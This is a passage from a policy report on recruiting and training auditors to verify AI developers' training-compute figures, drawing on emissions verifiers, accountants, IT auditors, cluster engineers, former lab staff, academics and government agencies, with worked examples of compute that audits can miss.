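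The first bottleneck was a shortage of bodies ready to accredit the verifiers. Twenty-four national accreditation bodies agreed to offer accreditation for the levy. On 30 June 2026, only nine were ready to take applications and three had begun accepting applicants from outside the EU, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags*. A later table, the European Commission's *State-of-play CBAM accreditation*, lists 13 as ready. By 7 October, 18 were ready and seven were taking applicants from outside the EU, according to GreenSutra's *Which National Accreditation Bodies accept CBAM applications?*

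Accreditation then takes months. According to GreenSutra, a consultancy, assessors review the applicant's documents, assess its competence and watch it work. The European Commission adopted the accreditation rules, including the *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), on 20 November 2025. TÜV SÜD, a large German testing company, received its accreditation on 18 November 2026 (Pollution Online, *TÜV SÜD Receives CBAM Accreditation*, 2026). A week later, the steel certifier CARES announced that the Dutch accreditation body had accredited it (Haas, *CARES secures accreditation for EU CBAM verification*, 2026).

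So an established testing company needed almost exactly a year from the adoption of the rules to get accredited, even though the EU had tried to make this easy. The European Commission wanted accreditation bodies to take existing EU ETS accreditations into account, and *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) describes a fast track for firms that have one. A compute scheme would have no such accreditations to build on, and its accreditation bodies would have to learn the subject before they could assess applicants. A year from published rules to the first accredited compute auditor therefore looks optimistic.

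It is less clear whether the levy has strained the verifiers themselves. Shanghai Metals Market calls the shortage of verification capacity a more pressing problem than the carbon cost. It compares about 12,000 applicants for permission to import under the levy with some 403 verifiers accredited for the EU ETS. The comparison is weak because verifiers visit producers, and one steelworks can supply many importers, so the number of visits needn't match the number of applicants. The 403 is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's figures, which total only 205 even after adding aviation verifiers and every case of a verifier working in a second country.

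Better evidence comes from *Verification of emission*, on the Luxembourg government's environment portal, which warns of a temporary shortage of verifiers and advises importers to plan on using default values for 2026. Verifiers normally have to visit each production site in person in the first year, so they can't do all the work remotely. Verification of the 2026 data isn't due until September 2027, so nobody has missed a deadline yet. The first nine months of 2027 will show whether there are enough verifiers, since many of the same firms will also have to verify EU ETS reports by the end of March.

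For a recruiter, that means competing for the same people at the worst time of year. This matters little if the need is small, since six embedded teams with one metering specialist each would take six people, less than 1% of a workforce of 940. Staffing a weekday post at all 99 data centers on Epoch AI's list would take 138 people, or about 15%, and competition from the levy would then be a serious problem.

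A compute regulator could also copy how the levy copes with a shortage of verifiers. An importer without verified figures uses the default value plus a mark-up, which Shanghai Metals Market gives as 10% in 2026 and 30% from 2028. The mark-up gives producers a reason to pay for verification, and according to Luxembourg's portal, the EU lowered it for 2026 and 2027 because verifiers might be scarce. A compute regulator could assume 60% utilization for any run without an audit. On Meta's reported chip-hours, this would put Llama 3.1 405B at about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25. Developers near a threshold would then want an audit, and the others could wait until there were enough auditors. The default would still depend on the developer's own count of chip-hours, so it can't replace all audits.

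### Financial auditors

Financial auditing is a far larger profession than emissions verification. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 1.6 million accountants and auditors, although most of them keep accounts or prepare taxes rather than audit other companies. Signing an audit opinion in the US requires a certified public accountant (CPA) license. CPAs have a degree with substantial accounting coursework, have passed a four-part exam and have worked under supervision for at least a year.

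The supply of new accountants has been shrinking. US colleges awarded roughly 80,000 accounting degrees a year in the early 2010s and about 55,000 in the 2023–24 academic year. Many states have responded by letting candidates replace a fifth year of study with more work experience, and enrollment has started to recover. The shortage hardly limits the size of a compute audit workforce of 22 or 36 people, but it does affect who is available. A firm that is short of experienced managers will be reluctant to assign its best ones to a market with six clients.

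Financial auditors could do several parts of a compute audit with standard techniques. They could check the number of chips against purchase contracts, delivery notes and the asset register. Once someone has explained what the logs record, they could also sample chips and days and trace averages to the raw logs. Accountants already sign conclusions about quantities other than money. The international standard ISAE 3410 covers their assurance work on greenhouse gas statements, so a firm wouldn't have to invent the form of a compute opinion from scratch.

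Financial auditors' most useful skill may be finding what a company left out of its records. A missing debt won't be on the company's list of debts, so auditors look for it by checking what each payment made after the end of the year was for. A compute auditor can similarly start from the total chip-hours available and check how they were used, since checking only the declared training runs would miss any undeclared ones. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips available for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours, and its records account for 190 million. The other 26 million are 12% of the total, which could pass for ordinary idle time but is enough to train Llama 3.1 405B at 40% utilization.

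But the financial auditor can't say whether the chips really were idle, because recognizing idle chips in the records takes knowledge of cluster operation. Judging utilization and the parameter estimate takes specialist knowledge too. Three to six months of training, including two or three supervised audits, might be enough for an experienced auditor to manage the work and question a specialist's conclusions, but it wouldn't make that auditor a specialist.

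### IT and security auditors

IT auditors have more experience with the kind of evidence a compute auditor would use. They check who can change a system, whether its logs are complete and whether an administrator could delete an entry without leaving a trace. A compute auditor needs to check the same things before relying on any scheduler log. ISACA, the main professional association in the field, has awarded its Certified Information Systems Auditor credential to well over 150,000 people since 1978. Candidates must pass an exam and normally need five years of relevant experience, though education can replace some of it.

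Many of them work on SOC 2 examinations, in which a CPA firm uses a standard from the AICPA, the US accountants' institute, to report on how a company protects its customers' data and keeps its systems running. In the more demanding version, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over several months instead of on a single day. Technology companies often commission these reports because their customers ask for them, so an audit firm may well have employees who already know a cloud provider's or developer's systems.

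However, a SOC 2 report does not cover training compute. It might establish that nobody tampered with the scheduler's logs, even if those logs record chips as busy when they were waiting for data. IT auditors must also avoid their profession's habit of stopping once they have shown that a control works. A working control is only a reason to trust the records, and someone still has to calculate the compute figure from them.

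ISACA introduced an AI audit credential, Advanced in AI Audit, in 2025. It is open to people who already hold an established audit qualification, and its exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations and the use of AI tools in auditing. The credential identifies auditors with useful background in AI, but it doesn't show that they can calculate FLOP or spot a circular utilization figure. Employers should treat it as a reason to interview someone and then test those skills themselves.

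The AICPA has also announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents with quarterly technical tests (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The offering is evidence that accountants are willing to share an engagement with technical testers. However, the tests examine how agents behave, so the people who run them have no particular reason to know how the model was trained.

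IT auditors probably need the least retraining of the three occupations. Someone who has spent years reading system logs might learn to work with scheduler records in two or three months. The table compares what each occupation could contribute before retraining.

| Step | Emissions verifier | Financial auditor | IT or security auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the count | Needs a specialist | Needs a specialist | Needs a specialist |
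| Chips and hours | Can check equipment on site | Can check purchases and the asset register | Can test whether the logs are complete and protected |
| Speed, utilization and parameters | Needs a specialist | Needs a specialist | Needs a specialist |
| Cloud providers' records | Can trace totals to source | Can check bills and contracts | Can check configurations and access records |
| Energy use | Can do most of it | Can check invoices | Can check how the system collects readings |
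| Undeclared runs | Can look for unlisted equipment | Can compare capacity with declared use | Can search job and access records |

### The audit firms' case for rules

Avani Desai, who runs the security assessment firm Schellman, argues that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who reviews controls they helped design. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the auditors' work, but warns against making audits too expensive for smaller developers.

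Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so rules that favored accredited firms would help it win business. Her main factual point is still right, and the December deadlines didn't change that. She also concedes, slightly against her firm's interest, that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary but neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. If that is true of safety audits, it is at least as true of compute audits.

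Patrick Sullivan makes a related case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He wants rules for auditors like himself, arguing that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. He is vice president of strategy at a company that sells SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits, according to A-LIGN's *Patrick Sullivan*, so he is asking for protection from his own competitors, as he more or less admits. Still, his economic reasoning is sound. If a developer needs only a signed report and nobody checks its quality, the cheapest auditor gets the contract, and that can't be a firm that pays for a cluster engineer on every audit.

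Emissions verification and financial audit firms may soon be among the biggest employers of the people a compute audit needs, because the safety audits promised under the accord require many of the same skills. If recruiters wait until the law requires compute audits, the best IT auditors may already be committed to safety work for the accord's signatories.

### Would generalists approve whatever engineers tell them?

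The obvious objection to recruiting from any of the three occupations is that the auditor won't understand the answers. If an engineer says that utilization was 40% and an accountant records the figure without being able to check it, the developer gets a signature that looks like independent evidence. Such an audit would be worse than none, because readers would rely on it.

For decades, financial auditors have signed opinions on the value of oil reserves, pension obligations and complex derivatives without being geologists, actuaries or traders. They do this by using specialists under formal rules. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, sets these rules. Its standard AS 1210 covers specialists hired from outside, and AS 1201 covers those on the audit firm's own staff. Many other countries use the international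 standard ISA 620.

The rules have much in common. The auditor assesses the specialist's competence and objectivity, including any ties to the audited company, and agrees with the specialist on the work to be done. The auditor then evaluates the methods, assumptions and data behind the specialist's conclusion, and has to do more work if that conclusion conflicts with other evidence. Under ISA 620, the auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion, even when it relies on a specialist's work. Separate rules apply to specialists who work for the audited company, because their employer has a stake in the conclusion.

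In a compute audit, the developer's engineer is the company's expert, and the audit firm needs its own. Suppose the engineer claims 40% utilization. The audit firm's specialist asks how the engineer got that figure and finds that the claim is circular, because the figure was derived from tokens processed per second. The lead auditor can rely on the specialist to find this problem, but must understand why it matters and insist on an independent measurement. The standards don't require the signer to be an engineer, but they do require enough knowledge to judge whether an explanation is valid.

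Practice falls short of this. For *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (2015), Emily Griffith, Jacqueline Hammersley and Kathryn Kadous interviewed 24 experienced auditors and found that they tended to check the pieces of management's estimate one by one, instead of asking whether the whole made sense or preparing their own. This is close to the failure the objection describes. An auditor with that habit would confirm the number of chips, the hours and the datasheet speed, and still miss the circularity. In later interviews, published in 2020, Griffith also found that auditors tended to make their valuation specialists' work fit the view the auditors already held. So hiring a cluster engineer isn't enough if the lead auditor can tone down what the engineer found.

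Inspections give a broader but less precise measure. *PCAOB Chair Williams Urges Firms to Keep Up Momentum* reports significant improvements at the largest firms. The PCAOB's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in about 20% of the audits they reviewed at the four biggest US firms in 2024, down from 26% a year earlier. Such a deficiency means the auditor signed without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better. The figures don't separate out work that involved specialists. Still, they come from a profession with long experience, detailed standards and a regulator that reads its files, all of which compute auditing would lack at the start.

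Technical knowledge wouldn't prevent every failure either. When the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in bank accounts turned out not to exist. The accountants at its auditor, EY, understood bank balances, but for years EY had relied on documents from a trustee instead of getting confirmation directly from the bank. A model researcher who took a developer's word about its cloud bills would be making the same mistake, and researchers might be more likely to make it because nobody teaches them to get the bills from the cloud provider.

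The objection therefore holds for a generalist working alone, but it is too pessimistic about one who works with a specialist. How well the pair does depends on whether the specialist's doubts reach the final report. As a safeguard, the specialist could write a separate conclusion that the regulator can read and the lead auditor can't edit. A regulator could also test lead auditors before letting them sign, by giving each candidate an audit file in which a circular utilization figure makes the two compute estimates agree perfectly. Candidates who find the agreement reassuring aren't ready to sign, regardless of their credentials.

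## Recruiting data-center engineers, former developer staff and researchers

Audit teams need specialists who can tell a lead auditor when a utilization figure is circular. People who run clusters, people who have trained models at a developer and academics who study training all know things that accountants and emissions verifiers don't, but few of them have audited anything. A six-person embedded team needs one specialist in cluster operation and one in training methods, so covering the six companies that signed the White House accord takes six of each. That is a small number of people, but they are hard to recruit because AI developers want them too.

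### What data-center engineers can read

"Data-center engineer" can mean two different jobs. Facility engineers maintain the building, including its transformers, backup generators and cooling. Cluster engineers maintain the computers, the network, the job scheduler and the software that finds failed chips. An audit team would struggle without a cluster engineer, but it could manage without a facility engineer because an emissions verifier can do most of the metering work.

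Facility engineers would still improve the energy check. Engineers express the overhead for cooling and other building services as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power its computing equipment draws. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) puts the average at 1.52, but almost a quarter of its respondents work in a data center that averages below 1.3. Suppose a cluster's servers and network draw 1.1 kilowatts per chip and the building's meter shows 37 gigawatt-hours. That is 25.9 million chip-hours at a PUE of 1.3 and 22.1 million at 1.52. An auditor who applied the industry average to an efficient new site would therefore underestimate its chip-hours by about 15%, whereas a facility engineer would ask for the site's own cooling logs.

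Cluster engineers know what the chips' readings mean. Nvidia's monitoring software displays a figure called GPU utilization, which is the share of time the chip was running anything at all. A chip can show 100% utilization while running at only 35% of its peak speed. Anyone who put that 100% into the hardware formula would get nearly three times the correct result.

Network traffic and power draw also help show what a cluster was doing. Chips that train one large model have to exchange results every few seconds, so their power draw tends to rise and fall together. Chips that serve users work in smaller separate groups and are busiest when the users are awake. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could monitor their own use, gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of a data center for serving users when the whole site is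 training a single model. Monitoring the connections between machines could expose this, but it would not expose a developer that presented one large run as a series of unrelated runs. To catch that, someone has to check whether each job began by loading the model that the previous job saved, and a cluster engineer would know which storage logs to open.

The same engineer may not know which of the recorded operations count. During training, chips often repeat some calculations because storing the first results would take too much memory. The chip counters include these repeats, but the parameter formula does not. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP while its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. An engineer who trusts the counters would accuse an honest developer of underreporting. A specialist in training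 methods could explain the gap and check whether recomputation accounts for all of it. Repeating the entire forward pass once adds two operations per parameter to the usual six, an increase of a third, so if a developer blames recomputation for a gap of 50%, the auditor should ask what else the chips were doing.

### Hiring engineers during a construction boom

Data-center operators are short of staff. In Donnellan and colleagues' survey of April and May 2026, 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, and 28% had lost staff to competitors. The share reporting a gap in electrical skills has risen from 25% in 2023 to 38%. Deloitte found that data centers' job postings for electrical technicians had risen by more than 180%. A Google data-center lead said the United States has "hundreds of thousands" of open skilled-trade jobs (Fore 2026, *Google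 data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs*).

Most of these figures concern the people who build, wire and operate the buildings. They say little about cluster engineers, whose scarcity shows better in how few sites run the right hardware. Racks full of AI chips draw a lot of power, and only 24% of the operators in the Uptime survey have even one rack that draws 30 kilowatts or more. Most people with data-center experience have therefore probably never run a large training cluster. (The share of workers who have is likely to be higher than the share of sites, because the biggest AI facilities employ the most people.)

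Recruiters can look outside the industry for people to do the metering work. Kalser (2026) reports in *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds* that the staffing company Kelly Services recommends hiring from telecommunications and utility grid operations. Kelly makes its money by placing workers, but its advice suits audits fairly well because people who have maintained a utility's meters already know how meters fail.

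Retired data-center staff are another possible source of auditors. Uptime Institute (2025) thinks many employees who leave data centers after more than ten years of service are retiring rather than moving to a competitor. A few five-week audits a year might appeal to retirees who no longer want to be on call overnight. Their knowledge of power and cooling would still be useful, though few recent retirees will have run AI chips.

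### University supercomputing centers

Cluster engineers may be easier to find at universities. A supercomputing center shares one machine among many research groups, gives each group a budget of computing hours and has to account for how those hours were used. Staff who already check a machine's capacity against the hours billed to its users could readily do the same with a developer's chip-hours to look for undeclared runs, although the developer would be less cooperative than a research group.

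Some centers have also supported large training runs for language models. In 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost two-thirds of the EU threshold. Engineers who kept that run going have seen most of the records an auditor would ask for.

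It is harder to show that companies compete less for these people, because the Uptime figures don't separate out universities. Universities generally pay less than technology companies, so an audit firm could outbid them, but so could any AI developer. Permanent hiring would also harm a small center, where two departures might remove most of the expertise on one machine. Borrowing an engineer for a single audit would do less harm, and the engineer would return to the center having seen a much larger cluster.

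Supercomputing staff would have to stop judging chips by their 64-bit speed. This is usually the headline speed of a traditional supercomputer, because scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers. An H100 is about fifteen times faster with 16-bit numbers, so an engineer who used its 64-bit speed to estimate the compute of a 16-bit training run would underestimate it by that factor.

### Where compute can go uncounted

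The formulas for training compute assume a single run with a beginning, an end and a token count. People who have trained models at a developer know that a finished model usually comes from several related runs, and that the total compute depends on which runs the developer includes.

Restarts are the simplest case. Engineers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and go back to an earlier one when training goes wrong. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a run, stops, and later spends another 7 × 10^24 continuing from the last checkpoint. If it reports the continuation as a new model, each run is below 10^25, although the released model took 1.5 × 10^25 in total.

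Developers can also merge models by averaging the parameters of several copies. Suppose a base model takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer then trains one copy on code, one on mathematics and one on conversation, using 2 × 10^24 for each. If the rules count all three copies, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25. Tracing only one copy back to the start gives 8 × 10^24, which leaves out the training of the other two. Adding the three complete histories gives 2.4 × 10^25, which counts the base model three times. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that attach a verifiable receipt to each intermediate result, so that an auditor could trace every contribution without double-counting. Until developers use such chips, someone has to work out by hand which models were built from which.

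In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Training a student with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B generated those tokens, that took another 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^25. Whether the teacher's share counts depends on the unresolved conflict over synthetic data, but the auditor first has to discover that there was a teacher. Watching what enters the cluster isn't enough because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, a developer can generate synthetic data inside it.

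Reinforcement learning is probably where an auditor could miss the most compute today. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer trains the model on some of the results. Suppose the model writes 16 attempts of equal length and the developer trains on four. Writing a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so the writing takes 16 × 2 = 32 units of compute and the training takes 4 × 6 = 24. An auditor who applies the parameter formula only to the training tokens finds 24 of the 56 units, or 43%. The writing may also run on separate machines, with the same software that serves customers, so it may appear in the logs as inference (using a model rather than training it). Someone who has worked on such a system would ask for those logs on the first day, while a careful outsider might not think to ask until the third week.

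Former developer staff are hard to replace mainly because they can tell quickly when an answer is wrong. An academic can learn all of the arithmetic from published methods, but papers rarely cover how engineers at a large company label their jobs, which records they neglect when a run is behind schedule, or whether an odd explanation is one that a competent team would give. According to the United Nations University (UNU), developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training durations for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

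### Who has left developers to assess them

A few people have already made this kind of move. Beth Barnes, for example, left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR. She had earlier done work unusually close to compute auditing. According to her METR staff biography, *Beth Barnes*, she worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more compute and data.

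Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for outside audits of frontier models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

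Two more departures became public in September 2026. Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team, announced that he would join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that political will for restraint is unlikely while no one outside the companies can see the frontier, and says he wants to show that independent checks are possible. Josh Engels of Google DeepMind was also moving into independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

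These moves show that some people will leave a developer for outside oversight, even at a cost. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher who resigned over safety that month, left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The moves are weaker evidence about compute auditors, because Barnes, Brundage and Benton worked mainly on safety, evaluation or policy and gave reasons related to the risks of AI. Someone who spent five years keeping pre-training runs going may not share those worries, or may find checking other people's logs dull.

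Prominent model builders have tended to go to competitors. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, were leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic within a week of each other. A mid-level engineer who has restarted a few hundred failed training jobs would be more useful to an audit than someone that famous, but news outlets don't report where those engineers go.

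### How many candidates there are, and how long their knowledge lasts

Any estimate of how many former staff might become auditors is a guess. One loose indicator is an open letter from July 2026. 金融界 reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed it, warning that AI may be advancing faster than people can control it. If 5% of the signers leave their employers each year, a tenth of those know how large training runs work, and between a fifth and a half of that group would consider audit work, there would be one to three candidates a year. All three proportions are invented, and the signers are only some of the developers' employees, so the true number could easily be several times higher. Still, anyone who needs six training specialists at once should not expect them all to come from this source.

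The knowledge of former developer staff also goes out of date. The phases after pre-training used a negligible share of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, but about a fifth for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. An engineer who left a developer in autumn 2024 could have honestly believed that an auditor can ignore the later phases. Still, people's skills surely last longer than an audit's findings about AI systems, which Brundage and colleagues warn may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

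Some of what former developer staff know will stay accurate much longer than the rest. The backward pass will still take about twice as many operations as the forward pass, but the names of a company's internal tools, the way it divides reinforcement learning between clusters and the number formats it prefers might stay the same for only a year, at a guess. A cooling-off period is sensible, but a long one would use up much of that year. Regular audits would keep auditors' knowledge current, provided the auditors see real training records and not just summaries.

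### Academics

Brundage and colleagues write that "the large talent pool in academia is impossible to ignore" for anyone who wants to expand auditing quickly. They propose extra training for graduate students, postdocs and professors, who they believe already have many of the technical skills and could use the income and experience. People without accreditation could still take limited roles, such as technical analysis. This looks practical for compute audits, since a postdoc could calculate the parameter estimate under a lead auditor's supervision long before qualifying to sign off on an audit.

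The supply of AI researchers outside industry has grown recently, which gives recruiters more people to approach. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 288 new AI PhDs from US and Canadian universities who went into industry in 2024, against 145 who went into academia and nine into government. Industry's share was 65%, down from 77% in 2022. The report attributes all the growth since 2022 to academia, but academia accounted for 66 of the 80 additional graduates and industry for eight. Graduates may now prefer universities, or companies may not have been hiring more of them.

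Few academics will have the right experience. UNU reports that companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, so most academics have never handled the records of a frontier training run. If 5% of the 327 PhDs who entered academia from 2022 to 2024 had worked on large-scale training systems, that would be about 16 people, and some of them will since have joined a developer.

Besides labor, academics can contribute new ways of testing records. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a method for checking fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced. The contractor seals its training records as it goes, and a verifier later re-runs a sample of the steps. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was fine-tuned for 100 steps with three falsehoods planted: a false error score at step 19, a false figure for the size of the update at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The verifier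 accepted the first seven steps it tried and then rejected step 35, where the record gave an update of zero and the re-run gave about 0.085. The check took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

The same procedure would be prohibitively expensive for a frontier model if it took 40% of the training time, but an auditor could re-run far fewer steps. Re-running one in every thousand steps of the Llama 3.1 405B run would take the original cluster just under two hours, plus setup time. Timing those steps would also give the auditor an independent utilization figure. In the researchers' tests, the training statistics pointed to altered learning rates more consistently than to skipped updates, so an auditor who re-ran only the steps that looked suspicious would miss some kinds of tampering. The auditor also couldn't re-run training that the developer never recorded.

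### Independent compute estimators

Researchers who estimate training compute from public evidence, especially those at Epoch AI, already do the work closest to auditing it. They are used to deciding what counts toward a total, and they label their estimates by confidence, which many auditors would be uncomfortable doing. They have also measured how far off their estimates can be when they infer compute from a model's test scores.

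Estimating training compute from outside a company is still a different job from auditing it. Estimators start with too little information, most of which the developer published for other reasons, while auditors receive thousands of pages that the developer selected with the audit in mind. Estimators who have never had to ask why a particular log is missing could trust those pages too readily.

They also have a stake in their earlier numbers. Someone who published an estimate for Grok 4 might scrutinize records that contradict it more than records that agree with it. An audit firm can avoid this by giving the work to a colleague who had no part in the estimate, but the field is so small that the firm may not have one. For example, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI is among Brundage's co-authors on *Frontier AI Auditing*, and IFP's *Miles Brundage* lists Brundage as an adviser to Epoch.

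If these estimators became auditors and saw a developer's confidential figures, they could no longer freely publish estimates of its models. Private auditing would improve, but the public would lose one of its few outside checks at a time when developers are disclosing less. It would make more sense to recruit one or two estimators to train others than to hire the whole group.

### What each group would have to learn

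The table sets the three groups against the steps of a compute audit, before any retraining.

| Step | Data-center and supercomputing engineers | Former developer staff | Academics and estimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the count | Need a specialist | Can map the phases of training | Can apply the definition to published methods |
| Chips and hours | Can read scheduler and failure logs | Can connect restarted or renamed jobs | Can design the sample |
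| Speed and utilization | Cluster engineers can do most of it | Can do it if they ran large jobs | Can design a re-run of sampled steps |
| Parameter estimate | Need a specialist | Can do it | Can do it |
| Comparison of the two | Can test the hardware inputs | Can judge whether an explanation is plausible | Can work out how large a gap to expect |
| Cloud providers' records | Can do most of it | Can suggest what the work was | Can estimate an upper limit |
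| Energy use | Facility engineers can do it | Need a specialist | Can check the arithmetic |
| Undeclared runs | Can find unexplained use of chips | Know which records and teams to ask about | Can compare test scores with declared compute |

Together, these groups have the technical skills that verifiers and accountants are missing, but they lack practice in handling evidence from a company that may have a reason to mislead them. The training times below are guesses.

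Engineers would need a few weeks of training on the rules for counting compute, with worked cases such as recomputation and merged models, followed by a supervised audit. Changing their habits may take longer, because a good engineer who finds a gap in a log wants to repair it, while an auditor has to leave the log unchanged, keep a copy, and find out who could have caused the gap and whether the missing hours would have changed the compute total.

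Former developer staff could learn the legal definition in a week or two. They would then need perhaps two supervised audits, preferably at companies where they have never worked, to stop relying on memory. Remembering how a team handled checkpoints in 2025 can help them decide which records to request, but they still need to check the records. They also have to learn to interview engineers much like their old colleagues without accepting an answer just because they would have given it themselves.

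Academics and estimators would probably need the longest training, three to six months, much of it on a working cluster. They would have to learn to trace a figure to an original record and to keep files that another auditor can follow. They may find it hardest to decide by a fixed date whether the evidence is good enough to sign off on, and to refuse if it isn't, because as researchers they could publish an estimate with wide error bars and revise it the next year.

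## Drawing on government technical agencies

Governments already employ some of the people an audit team needs, including AI researchers, engineers who run very large computers and officials who track exported chips. These staff don't depend on developers' fees. But the agencies with the best skills are small or have other work to do, and few can make a developer open its records.

### The American and British AI institutes

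The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the center is industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems, and companies take part voluntarily. Its six teams cover agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, frontier assessment and partnerships.

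None of these teams has the job of checking training compute. CAISI's measurement scientists could help decide how large a gap between two compute estimates is acceptable, and its AI engineers could probably calculate the parameter estimate. But they mostly test finished models, which doesn't require scheduler logs or power readings.

CAISI also has little money to expand. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times as much as CAISI. The gap is smaller there because Transformer counts $15 million for CAISI in 2026, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The think tank IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, 22 compute auditors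 would cost $7.7 million a year, more than three-quarters of CAISI's regular budget. CAISI could perhaps lend one or two people to develop methods, but it couldn't staff the audits.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is in a better position. It has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer. AI Directory's *UK AI Security Institute model for government AI testing* repeats the institute's own statement that it has over 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the ratio also holds for technical staff, CAISI has around 30. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none from CAISI. AISI could therefore lend people who understand training methods, but it has no direct regulatory powers, so a developer could refuse to show those people its logs.

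### The EU AI Office

Unlike the two institutes, the AI Office can legally demand a developer's records. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and policy officers. Many work on other parts of the AI Act or on promoting AI in Europe. Compute audits would fit best in the safety unit, but its proposed 100 staff would have many other tasks. The office's lawyers can settle which operations count toward training compute, but the office would still need people who have run a cluster.

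### Energy laboratories

Three of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories run some of the fastest scientific computers in the world: Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore. Each machine has more than 35,000 accelerator chips, over twice as many as the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B. In 2023, researchers at Oak Ridge tested ways of training models with up to a trillion parameters on Frontier. They measured utilization, the input that an outside auditor finds hardest to check, and reported values of 32% to 38%.

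Each of these laboratories employs thousands of people, but only a small group keeps each supercomputer running. If the three laboratories each lent two cluster engineers for a year, they would supply the six that embedded teams need. The laboratories would lose some of their most useful staff, so a regulator would have to pay for replacements as well as the engineers' salaries.

The government already has some practice in pooling experts. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group that brings together staff from Commerce, Energy, Defense, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health to test models for national security risks. A compute audit could draw staff from several agencies in the same way. However, Transformer notes that the Energy Department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI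 companies, and a laboratory that works with a developer shouldn't send the engineers who check that developer's figures.

### Export control officers

The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, enforces US export controls. Its officers visit foreign buyers for end-use checks, confirming that restricted goods are where the buyer said they would be. For AI chips, an officer can compare serial numbers in the server hall with shipping documents. This is close to what a compute auditor does with an asset register. It can also uncover an undeclared cluster, but it doesn't show what the chips computed.

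The bureau has few such officers to spare. For years, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. In October 2025, Axios reported that Commerce Department layoffs had reached the bureau, including staff who dealt with Silicon Valley and answered companies' compliance questions. Asking the bureau for its records of chip shipments makes more sense than asking it for staff.

| Public body | Most useful contribution | Main obstacle |
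|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Measurement methods, parameter estimate | About 30 technical staff, voluntary access |
| UK AISI | Knowledge of training methods | No power to demand records |
| EU AI Office | Legal authority, scope of the count | Few people with cluster experience |
| US energy laboratories | Cluster operation, utilization | Small groups, ties to developers |
| US export control bureau | Chip counts, undeclared clusters | Very few officers in the field |

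### When a public body should audit directly

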